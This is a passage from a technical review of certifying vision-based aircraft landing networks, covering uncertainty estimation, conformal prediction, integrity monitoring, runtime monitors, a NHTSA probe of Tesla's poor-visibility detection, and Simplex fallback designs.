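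The limit must therefore come from knowledge of how the image and the estimate are produced. Camera geometry determines how fast the runway's corners move across the image as the aircraft moves, and a verifier might bound how fast the network's output can change with the pixels. For some errors, no useful limit exists. If moving half a metre makes the network switch from the runway to a taxiway 20 m away, S is at least 40, and G would have to be below 0.025, so the autopilot would hardly respond to the camera. The basic theorem also treats the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone. A passing cloud changes the image while the aircraft is in the same place, and extending the theorem to such changes requires a bound on how the network responds to them.

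## Error bounds reported by the learned estimator itself

Dean and colleagues' guarantee for the whole loop requires a bound on the network's largest error. A Kalman filter needs only the variance R of each measurement's error. R should vary with the image, because a runway corner is much harder to locate from 3,000 m in haze than from 500 m in clear air. Engineers can train the network to output this variance along with each position. Under EASA's *Concept Paper*, such estimates may also feed monitors that contribute to the safety case.

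### Training a network to estimate its own error

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network that marks the four corners of a runway and outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate of each corner. Nobody can label an image with the correct standard deviation, so training relies on a penalty that is smallest when the network reports the right one. For an error e and a reported standard deviation σ, the usual penalty is

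e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

Averaged over many similar images, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. If that error is 1 pixel², the average loss is 0.50 for a reported σ of 1 pixel, 0.82 for 2 pixels and 1.31 for 0.5 pixels. Reporting half the correct σ therefore raises the loss more than reporting double.

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 95 per cent of its 95 per cent intervals contain the true value, and 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, but not the larger networks trained with newer methods in 2017. The usual correction is to rescale the reported values using held-out data. The runway network of Valentin and colleagues was slightly overconfident, and they suggest enlarging its standard deviations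 by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

Calibration is an average over images, so it can hide large differences between them. For example, a network might report a 95 per cent interval of ±4 m for every image. If 5 per cent of images are hazy, and the interval always contains the true offset in clear air but never in haze, the intervals are perfectly calibrated.

A good fit at 95 per cent is also weak evidence about very rare errors. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added calibrated error estimates to existing detectors without changing the positions they output. On everyday photographs of people, a distribution with heavier tails than the normal fitted the errors better. The normal distribution fitted well on Airbus's landing images, but the safety assessment concerns errors far beyond those in any test set. A normal distribution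 and a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, can be scaled to have the same 95 per cent interval. An error with a probability of one in ten million under the normal distribution then has a probability of roughly one in a thousand under the Student's t.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, which lead to different work for the applicant:

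- Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data themselves, from sensor noise, collection errors or inconsistent labels. From 3,000 m, the example runway is 15 pixels wide and its edges blur into the grass. Two careful labellers may place a corner half a pixel apart, which is 1.5 m on the ground.
- Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. The training data do not adequately cover the ODD, or the ODD's description is incomplete. If no training image shows snow banks beside a runway, the network may mistake a bank for the runway's edge.

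More images of snow banks would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but more images from 3,000 m would not reduce the aleatory uncertainty, because the edges would be no sharper. EASA asks applicants to list and classify every source of uncertainty, minimise the aleatory ones as far as practicable, and allow for them in any numerical safety assessment. For the epistemic ones, it refers applicants to the learning assurance objectives. The safety calculation therefore need not include a number for epistemic uncertainty, but its validity depends on the data and tests having made that uncertainty small.

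A standard deviation that a network learns from past errors has the same limitation. Cima and colleagues write that it makes sense to learn one only for inputs from the training distribution. Klushyn and colleagues ran their landing network outside its training distribution, on foggy approaches to Charlotte, North Carolina. The network failed on several images, and its reported errors did not consistently grow to match.

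One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their answers. If five networks put the offset between 1.8 and 2.2 m, they have probably all learned the same thing about such images, whereas answers spread over 15 m show that they have not. Another method, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, add the variance of these repeated answers to the average variance the network outputs. But networks trained on the same images can also give the same wrong answer, as when all five might mistake the snow bank for the runway's edge.

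### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around a trained network's output without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. It needs a separate set of labelled calibration images and computes a score for each one, such as the absolute error in metres. Dividing that error by the network's reported standard deviation also works, and makes the intervals wider for difficult images.

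The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the n calibration scores and the score of a new image are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Ignoring ties, it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). For a miss rate of at most α, the team therefore chooses

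k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 999 calibration scores and a miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 3.2 m, the system reports each new offset with a margin of ±3.2 m, and the true offset has a 1 per cent probability of lying outside that margin.

This argument holds for any network, however badly trained, though a poor one gets wide intervals. The difficulty with safety targets is the amount of data they require. At a miss rate of 10⁻⁷, a valid interval is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires at least 9,999,999 scores. With exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error, and a single mislabelled image could set it. If each approach supplies one independent score, the fleet of a thousand aircraft that recorded 1.46 million approaches a year would need about seven years to collect enough scores.

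The guarantee is also an average, both over inputs and over possible calibration sets. Like calibration, it can hide a rare condition in which the system always misses. For nine out of ten calibration sets of 999 scores, the margin the team computes will have a miss rate between about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. A larger calibration set narrows this range but does not prevent the misses in the rare condition.

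Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because successive images from one approach tend to share the same errors. The team can instead treat each approach as one unit and use its largest error as the score. The 990th smallest of 999 scores bounds the error throughout a new approach with 99 per cent probability. This requires 999 recorded approaches instead of 100 seconds of video, and the new approach must still come from the same mix of airports and weather as the recorded ones.

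### Conformal boxes around runways

Many landing systems first draw a box around the runway, crop the image to it and look for the runway's corners in the crop. A box that cuts off a corner can make the position estimate unreliable. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes from two standard detectors to contain the whole runway with a stated probability.

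They trained the detectors on synthetic images from LARD and used its test set, which also contains real images, for the conformal experiments. Each side of the box has its own score, the distance by which the true runway extends beyond it. They allowed each of the four sides a miss rate of 7.5 per cent, which keeps the total within 30 per cent even if no two sides ever miss on the same image. They then moved each side outwards, either by a fixed number of pixels or by a percentage of the box's size.

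| Measure | Original boxes | Enlarged boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual precision score, which requires sufficient overlap | 97 to 98% | 93 to 97% |
| Stricter score, which also requires the box to contain the whole runway | About 1% | 53 to 57% |
| Share of boxes containing the whole runway | Not given | 74 to 77% |

The original detectors score nearly perfectly on the usual measure, but almost none of their boxes would have been safe to crop to. Correcting this meant enlarging the boxes, which were about 190 pixels across, by only 7 to 12 pixels per side on average. The enlarged boxes contained the runway more often than the required 70 per cent of the time because misses on different sides often coincide, and the margins are set for the case in which no box misses on more than one side.

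A 30 per cent miss rate shows that the method works, but it is far too high for landing. Even if all 2,315 images in the test set were used for calibration, the lowest total miss rate the method could guarantee would be 4/2,316, or 0.17 per cent, because it divides the miss rate among the four sides of the box. The scores also come only from boxes paired with a labelled runway, so the guarantee does not cover runways that the detector fails to detect.

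The miss rate does not have to be divided among the points if one score covers them all. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes such a score, by Yang and Pavone, which multiplies each point's error by the network's confidence in that point and keeps the largest product. A single threshold on this score gives a circle around each predicted point, smaller where confidence is higher, and the stated probability applies to all the true points lying inside their circles simultaneously. An aircraft's position depends on all the corners, so this joint guarantee carries over to the position.

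### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation faced a similar problem earlier, because a receiver's usual accuracy does not protect an aircraft when one satellite's clock jumps. Aviation's answer is a set of definitions that Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, carry over to cameras:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that is tolerable for the operation.
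- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit while the system still presents the position as usable.
- The protection level is a bound on the current error that the system computes in flight. It holds with the required probability even if a measurement is faulty and the fault has gone undetected.

The crew may use the system if the protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level is above the limit, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

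A satellite navigation receiver detects faults by comparing redundant measurements, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. With more than four satellites, the measurements can be inconsistent, and RAIM raises an alarm if no position fits them all within their expected noise.

A simplified example shows how to derive a protection level from this test. Suppose two independent sources each measure the sideways offset with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the system uses their average. Each source has a gross fault with probability 10⁻⁴. The permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁷, split equally between noise and faults.

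1. The difference between the sources has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. An alarm threshold of 6.2 m gives one false alarm in 100,000.
2. One of the sources is faulty with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the test may miss a fault at most once in 4,000 cases. It achieves this for faults larger than 11.2 m.
3. A fault of 11.2 m in one source moves the average by 5.6 m.
4. Noise alone moves the average by more than about 3.9 m with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸.

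Adding the two movements gives a protection level of about 9.4 m. The system may be used for operations with an alert limit of 10 m but not 5 m, although its typical error is 0.7 m.

### The same check on four runway corners

Valentin and colleagues applied RAIM to a network by treating each runway corner as a satellite. Four corners with two coordinates each give eight measurements, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements' worth of redundancy remains. Their system works as follows:

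1. The network receives a crop of 224 × 224 pixels containing the runway and outputs the corners with their standard deviations.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The system projects the runway's surveyed corners back into the image from that position and measures how far they lie from the network's corners.
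4. It divides these distances by the reported standard deviations, squares them and adds them up, with a correction for the geometry. If the sum is too large, it rejects the whole set.

When the reported errors are correct and independent, the sum exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). A threshold of 23 therefore gives about one false alarm in 100,000.

The training set had 10,093 LARD images and the validation set had 1,261. The best network placed corners with an average error of 0.5 pixels. A smaller network, with an average error of 0.8 pixels, was used for the integrity experiments. On validation images, its sums closely followed the theoretical distribution. Shifting the far end of the runway by 184 m in every image, to imitate a fault the network had made, produced sums that were clearly separate from the normal ones.

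The experiment provides good evidence that the check detects one kind of gross error, but it did not cover others. Because the images were split at random rather than by runway, the reported errors may also be less well calibrated at a new airport.

As Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, the check weakens as the corners' errors become more correlated, and it fails completely when the correlation is perfect. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, some aircraft position fits all four perfectly. The sum is then as small as for a correct answer, but the estimate is wrong by the distance between the runways.

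The 2025 system could reject measurements but did not compute a protection level. Bruvik and colleagues added one and tested it in simulation on a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with corner errors of 1 pixel and a permitted integrity risk of 10⁻⁵. At 2 km, the protection level exceeded 700 m along the track and was 24 to 52 m sideways and vertically, about half the runway's width or more. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels at 2 km fell to under 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. Using more points (30 along the runway's edges) also reduced the along-track level at 1 km from over 400 m to below 26 m.

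All of these figures assume that each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the others. Decades of monitoring support such a number for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that no comparable record exists for networks. Independence is also doubtful, because a misplaced runway edge moves two corners at once. If corners failed independently, two would fail together in about six images out of 100 million, which is negligible. But if a misplaced edge occurred in one image in 10,000, its probability would be ten times the entire permitted risk, and the method cannot monitor double faults with only four corners.

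### When a network feeds a filter

Cima and colleagues treat the network as a sensor whose measurements go to a classical filter. They advise limiting it to single images, so that conventional, analysable software handles everything that depends on time. The network's errors must then satisfy the filter's usual assumptions of zero mean, known variance and no correlation.

Learning assurance does not establish these properties, because it limits the average size of the error, which can be small even if the network's estimate is always 0.5 m too far left. The variance is also harder to obtain than it seems. Klushyn and colleagues, whose network is meant to supply a Kalman filter, found that its predicted errors were less well calibrated for positions in metres than for positions in the image. They attribute this to the tangent approximation, which is poor when the runway spans few pixels, and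 to small errors in the camera's assumed lens and mounting, which the calculation ignores.

The most damaging problem is that errors are correlated in time. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which may disappear if a single pixel changes, from errors in a region where training data were scarce or the task is harder. Isolated errors may be independent from one image to the next. In a poorly covered region, one large error makes another likely, so the filter receives a run of them. These runs come from epistemic uncertainty, which a network's reported variance captures least well.

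At ten images a second, gusts move the aircraft little between images, so let Q be 0.01 m² and keep R at 2 m². The filter then reports a standard deviation of 0.37 m, whatever the measurements are. Suppose that each measurement error has a variance of 2 m², as the filter assumes, but is correlated with the previous one.

| Correlation between successive errors | Reported standard deviation (m) | Actual standard deviation (m) | Measurements that fail the 5% innovation test |
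|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.35 | Almost none |

At a correlation of 0.9, a band of three reported standard deviations contains the true offset about 75 per cent of the time, instead of 99.7 per cent. The innovation test also raises fewer alarms than it should, because the filter treats slowly changing errors as aircraft motion. An engineer who looked only at the alarm rate would conclude that the filter was working better than designed.

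*Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (2023) lists several classical remedies. The simplest is to enlarge R. At a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 19 times as many images to average out the errors, so the engineer can raise R from 2 to 38 m². The filter then reports a standard deviation of 0.78 m, and the actual value is 0.76 m. However, the larger R weakens the innovation test, because a sudden 20 m jump is then only about three standard deviations from the prediction instead of almost 14.

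Another remedy adds the camera's slowly changing error to the state, so that the filter estimates it along with the offset. A third subtracts 0.9 times the previous measurement from the current one, which cancels the correlated part of the error. Both need a good value for the correlation, and the correlation in a network's errors may be quite different over a snow-covered airport than over a dry one.

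Russell and Reale instead train the network through the filter, penalising errors in the filter's final estimate. The network can then learn to report variances that compensate for the filter's wrong assumptions. This approach is better suited to improving performance than to certification, because the reported variance may no longer be the error variance of a single measurement, and a calibration test on single images could not then validate it.

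Cima and colleagues propose testing statistically whether the mean error is zero. If it is not, they recommend correcting the training data or, where that is impossible, finding the part of the input space where the systematic error occurs and handling it separately. They also recommend measuring the average error in each region of the operating conditions to find runs of errors.

They also mention combining the network with sensors that have different kinds of error, which can reveal a steady bias that the camera's own innovations cannot. This still depends on calibration, because the filter weights each source by the inverse of its variance. If the network reports a standard deviation of 0.4 m and a satellite receiver reports 4 m, the network gets 99 per cent of the weight. An 8 m error in the network's estimate then moves the combined estimate by 7.9 m. The two sources differ by only about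 two standard deviations, which is too little to reject either with confidence.

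## Runtime monitors

If a network outputs a badly wrong position with a small error estimate, the filter has little basis for giving that position less weight. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network's inputs, internal values or outputs during flight and can reject an estimate before the filter uses it. The monitor must correctly identify which estimates to reject, and the aircraft needs another source of guidance when it rejects one.

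### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the question they try to answer:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions that the developers stated.
- A distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. Most researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- A scope monitor checks whether the network is wrong on this image. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which its answer is correct.

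The table shows what a perfect monitor of each kind would do with three images from the same approach. The ODD in this example allows clear daylight with the sun at any angle.

| Image | ODD monitor | Distribution monitor | Scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crosswind has turned the nose by 14°, beyond the limit of 10°. The network marks the runway correctly. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| The pose is within limits, but glare makes the image brighter than any training image. The network still marks the runway correctly. | Accept | Reject | Accept |
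| Pose and brightness are ordinary. The network marks a taxiway. | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Only the taxiway image would send the aircraft to the wrong place, and only the scope monitor rejects it. A perfect scope monitor would make the other two monitors unnecessary, but it would need the correct answer for every image, which would make the network unnecessary too. Real scope monitors check the network's internal values or outputs for signs of error.

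Dario and colleagues reserve the name "distribution monitor" for methods that examine only the input, because an unusual value inside the network could result from either an unusual image or the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By this definition, many published out-of-distribution detectors are scope monitors.

### One working method of each kind

The ODD monitor in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the six ranges in the written ODD and rejects the image if any value is out of range. In an aircraft, these values would come from a satellite receiver and inertial sensors. A receiver too inaccurate to land by can still be used for this check. At 3,000 m, the lateral limit of 4° is about 210 m from the centreline, so a position error of 10 m rarely changes the result.

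The rule can only cover measured conditions. The LARD images have no weather records, so this monitor did not check for fog, even though the ODD excludes it. For automated parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive a longer list of conditions from fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the events that could cause it. The list includes illumination in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, and five bands of fog, the densest with visibility below 60 m. A car needs a sensor or a data service to check each condition.

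**Image statistics with learned limits.** The distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. For each measure, the developers fit a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example 1 per cent at each end. The monitor rejects any image with a value outside these limits. With the 1 per cent limits, it would reject at most 8 per cent of images from the training distribution. The method is fast and easy to inspect, but these four measures cannot distinguish a runway from a taxiway in the same light.

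**Boxes around internal features.** For each object it detects, the network computes a list of numbers in the last layer before its output. The developers collect these lists from training images that the network got right, group similar lists, and record the smallest and largest value of each number in each group. These limits define a box for each group. In flight, the monitor accepts a detection if its list falls inside one of the boxes.

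Suppose there are only two numbers. In one group, the first lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 5 and 6. In the other, the first lies between 7 and 8 and the second between 1 and 2. A detection with the values 2.4 and 5.7 passes. A detection with 7.5 and 5.5 fails because no correct detection combined those values, although each occurred separately. With a single box around both groups, it would have passed.

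This check misses two kinds of error. If the network finds nothing, there is no detection to check. If a taxiway produces the same internal values as a runway, the detection falls inside a box and passes.

### The test on 2,212 runway images

Dario and colleagues ran the three monitors with a small, fast object detector on 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 runways, none of which they had used in training. Each image contained one runway, and they counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway or marked anything else. A predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7, rather than the usual 0.5. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

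They measured each monitor by three shares of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The last two columns of the table follow from the other three.

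| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were justified | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
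| ODD and scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Distribution and scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and only about one rejection in four was justified. The error rate was 20.2 per cent across all images and still 17.7 per cent among those the monitors accepted.

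The result looks weaker still when compared with random rejection. Rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random would leave a residual hazard of 12.0 per cent, so most of the reduction to 10.5 per cent came from using fewer images. The ODD and distribution monitors did barely better than random rejection. The scope monitor did clearly better, with 38 per cent of its rejections justified. Adding the other two monitors to it raised the availability cost from 6.6 to 31.1 per cent but lowered the error rate among accepted images by less than half a percentage point.

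This comparison makes the ODD monitor look somewhat worse than it is. Learning assurance provides evidence only within the ODD, so the monitor is meant to reject estimates outside it, even correct ones. About a fifth of the test images were outside the pose limits. If an airliner on a normal approach is outside them less often, the monitor will reduce availability less in service than it did in the test.

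Some errors are also more serious than others. The network's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply that it marked nothing on at least roughly a tenth of the images. The rest of the system can notice when the network marks nothing, even without a monitor. A box around the wrong object is more dangerous, and the published figures do not show how many of those the monitors caught.

Dario and colleagues judge that the availability their monitors allow is too low for safety-critical use. How much a rejection matters depends on its timing. A filter can bridge a few rejected images scattered through each second, but if the monitor rejects every image from one airport, the landing system is useless there.

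### Images with fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same test images in five ways, each at three severity levels. The degradation did not change the recorded pose, so the ODD monitor could not react to it. The table gives some of the results as shares of all images.

| Degradation | Network wrong | Distribution monitor: residual hazard | Distribution monitor: availability cost | Scope monitor: residual hazard | Scope monitor: availability cost |
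|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Extreme brightness | 60.5% | 0 | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0 | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0 | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The distribution monitor left no residual hazard in extreme brightness or heavy noise because it rejected every image. Rejecting them all is sensible when the network is wrong on 82 per cent of them. In light noise, however, the network was right on 68 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those too. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such images should be rare. The monitor also detected fog, which is outside the ODD and which the pose check could not detect.

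Light and medium frosted blur were the exception. The monitor rejected about as many images as it had without degradation, and at medium severity the network was wrong more often on the images the monitor accepted (41 per cent) than on those it rejected (31 per cent). Presumably this kind of blur hardly changes the four statistics until it is severe. At the highest severity, the monitor rejected 72 per cent of images.

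The scope monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, accepted 94 per cent of the network's errors in heavy noise. Dario and colleagues explain that it depends on the network it monitors, so a disturbance that affects the network can also affect the monitor. The network may also have detected nothing in the noise, leaving the monitor with nothing to check. They recommend running the distribution monitor first and using the scope monitor only on the images that pass.

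### An unfamiliar image is not necessarily a wrong answer

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they recognise unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors monitors catch. Joris Guérin also co-authored the runway experiment, which applies the same principle.

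One argument is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. In one experiment, brightening a set of small photographs in steps reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and 38 per cent. Because the decline was gradual, any cutoff for calling the images unfamiliar is a choice. With so many pixels, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span, so only the training images themselves are indisputably familiar.

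A network can be right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones, so a clear boundary between the two would not solve the problem. To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on every pairing. They used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images.

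When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's categories, every answer on them was wrong, and the perfect detector rejected them all. In the median case, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or manipulated to mislead the network, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

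The 7 per cent depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 95 per cent of the errors. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, which is more realistic for an aircraft in service, the same detector catches only 2 per cent.

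The choice of measure also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six methods and found that a box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when they scored the methods on unfamiliar images. They improved it by leaving out training images that the network gets wrong, so that the boxes enclose only correct answers. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no increase in unnecessary rejections. Dario and colleagues built their boxes in the same way. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

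This argument about how to test monitors is convincing, but input checks are still useful. A team can count missed errors only on images with known answers, and it has no such images from conditions nobody anticipated. In those conditions, the only warning may be that an image is unlike any in the training set. The noise results support this, since a simple check on four statistics caught errors there that the scope monitor missed.

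### What EASA expects

In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to design the system to monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD, in both range and distribution, because the network's stated performance applies only there. The system should also check the outputs against limits on performance and confidence. The crew must learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act. EASA sets no minimum detection rate or maximum loss of availability, so each applicant has to derive both from the safety assessment.

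A rule can check whether a parameter is within range on each image, but checking whether the parameter's distribution has changed requires many images. One hazy approach may be normal, but a month of only hazy approaches means that conditions have changed. An applicant would therefore need a record of past inputs as well as a check on each new one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the situation representation, the network's internal description of the scene, as a third monitoring target in EASA's guidance, alongside inputs and outputs. It finds no established monitor for this target and proposes one. Developers first identify the internal features that the network relies on to calculate a position, such as those that respond to parts of the runway. If these features are absent, the monitor discards the position, even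 if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

This would catch a position estimate that the network derived from irrelevant parts of the image, but probably not one based on the wrong runway of a parallel pair, since that runway has all the right features.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system already in use on public roads, shows what can happen when a monitor of this kind fails. It steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road, and it perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

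NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not recognise that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further such crashes, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that the regulator was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

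The measures that Dario and colleagues use do not account for how late these alerts come. An alert one second before impact would count towards safety gain, because the monitor correctly detected a problem. At 65 mph, though, a car covers 29 m in that second, and many drivers would not yet have started to brake. A useful measure for a car would count an alert only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond.

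Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes show that the residual hazard is not zero, but estimating its size would require knowing how often the cameras were impaired and how often the system detected the impairment. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

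NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks for much of the missing information. For two versions of the visibility check, it requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the decision thresholds, and the numbers of training and test examples that contained fog, glare or dust. It also asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the changes led to more missed detections. It asks why a 2024 update changed the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Manufacturers have good reasons to reduce false alarms, since drivers tend to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, but raising a threshold to avoid them normally increases the residual hazard.

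The letter also quotes public statements, including Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's statement that the system "can operate in all conditions". An ODD monitor needs a stated boundary to check against, and a claim like this doesn't provide one.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which normally precedes a decision on whether to seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) opened the analysis in March, and it covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case, so it has not yet established that the system is defective.

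### Who certifies the monitor?

NHTSA's questions about training data imply that Tesla's visibility check is itself learned, which raises the regress objection. If an authority cannot certify a network because the network learned its task from examples, the authority has the same difficulty with a monitor that learned from examples. Adding a second such monitor to check the first does not help.

One reply is to end the chain with a monitor that is not machine-learned. Dario and colleagues point out that developers can verify and certify rule-based monitors. This is true of the pose check, which has a written specification and can go through conventional development assurance, but it was barely better than random rejection at catching errors. The limits in a rule may also be learned from data, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's fog limits were, and the rule is then only as good as that data.

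Another reply is that a learned monitor can be much simpler than the network it checks. The image-statistics monitor has eight limits, and a reviewer can trace every line of its code. The box monitor only compares numbers with stored limits. This simplicity makes it feasible to show that the monitors' code is correct, but testing is still needed to show whether the limits separate right answers from wrong ones. The box monitor also takes its numbers from the network, so it cannot be independent of the network's weaknesses.

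Defenders of monitors can also argue that a monitor need not be perfect. If a network is wrong on one image in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100, a wrong answer gets through on one image in 100,000. This calculation depends on the miss rate for the network's actual errors, which may be far higher than the rate for errors in general. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together missed 52 per cent of the errors.

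Measuring that miss rate requires errors, and a good network makes few. By the rule of three, if a monitor catches all of about 300 independent errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 1 per cent of errors. A network that is wrong on one image in 1,000 makes 300 errors in about 300,000 independent images, and one that is wrong on one in a million needs about 300 million. The team can create errors artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did with their shifted runway ends, but this tests the monitor only on the errors that somebody thought to create.

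A monitor with a modest, measured miss rate is still useful as an additional safeguard. It cannot yet justify a less rigorous standard for the network, and Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper does not allow a monitor to be used this way within one AI/ML constituent.

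## Fallback channels and redundancy

A fallback channel is a simpler, separately assured function that guides the aircraft when a monitor rejects the network's estimate. On an approach, it only has to take the aircraft safely away from the ground, which requires much less information than landing does.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance channel that nobody can fully assure normally controls the vehicle, a simple assured channel stands by, and switching logic chooses between them. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues, which Lui Sha summarised in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity.

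The logic must switch while the simple channel can still prevent an accident. Let R be the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. The design is safe under three conditions:

- The vehicle starts in R.
- From every state in R, the fallback has a safe action that leads to another state in R.
- The logic lets the untrusted channel act only if every state that could result before the fallback takes effect is also in R.

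The proof is by induction. If the vehicle is in R at one check, it will still be in R at the next, whichever channel is in control. The argument doesn't depend on how good the untrusted channel is. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the time before the fallback takes effect includes detecting the problem, switching channels, and waiting for the engines or brakes to respond.

### A go-around from 200 feet

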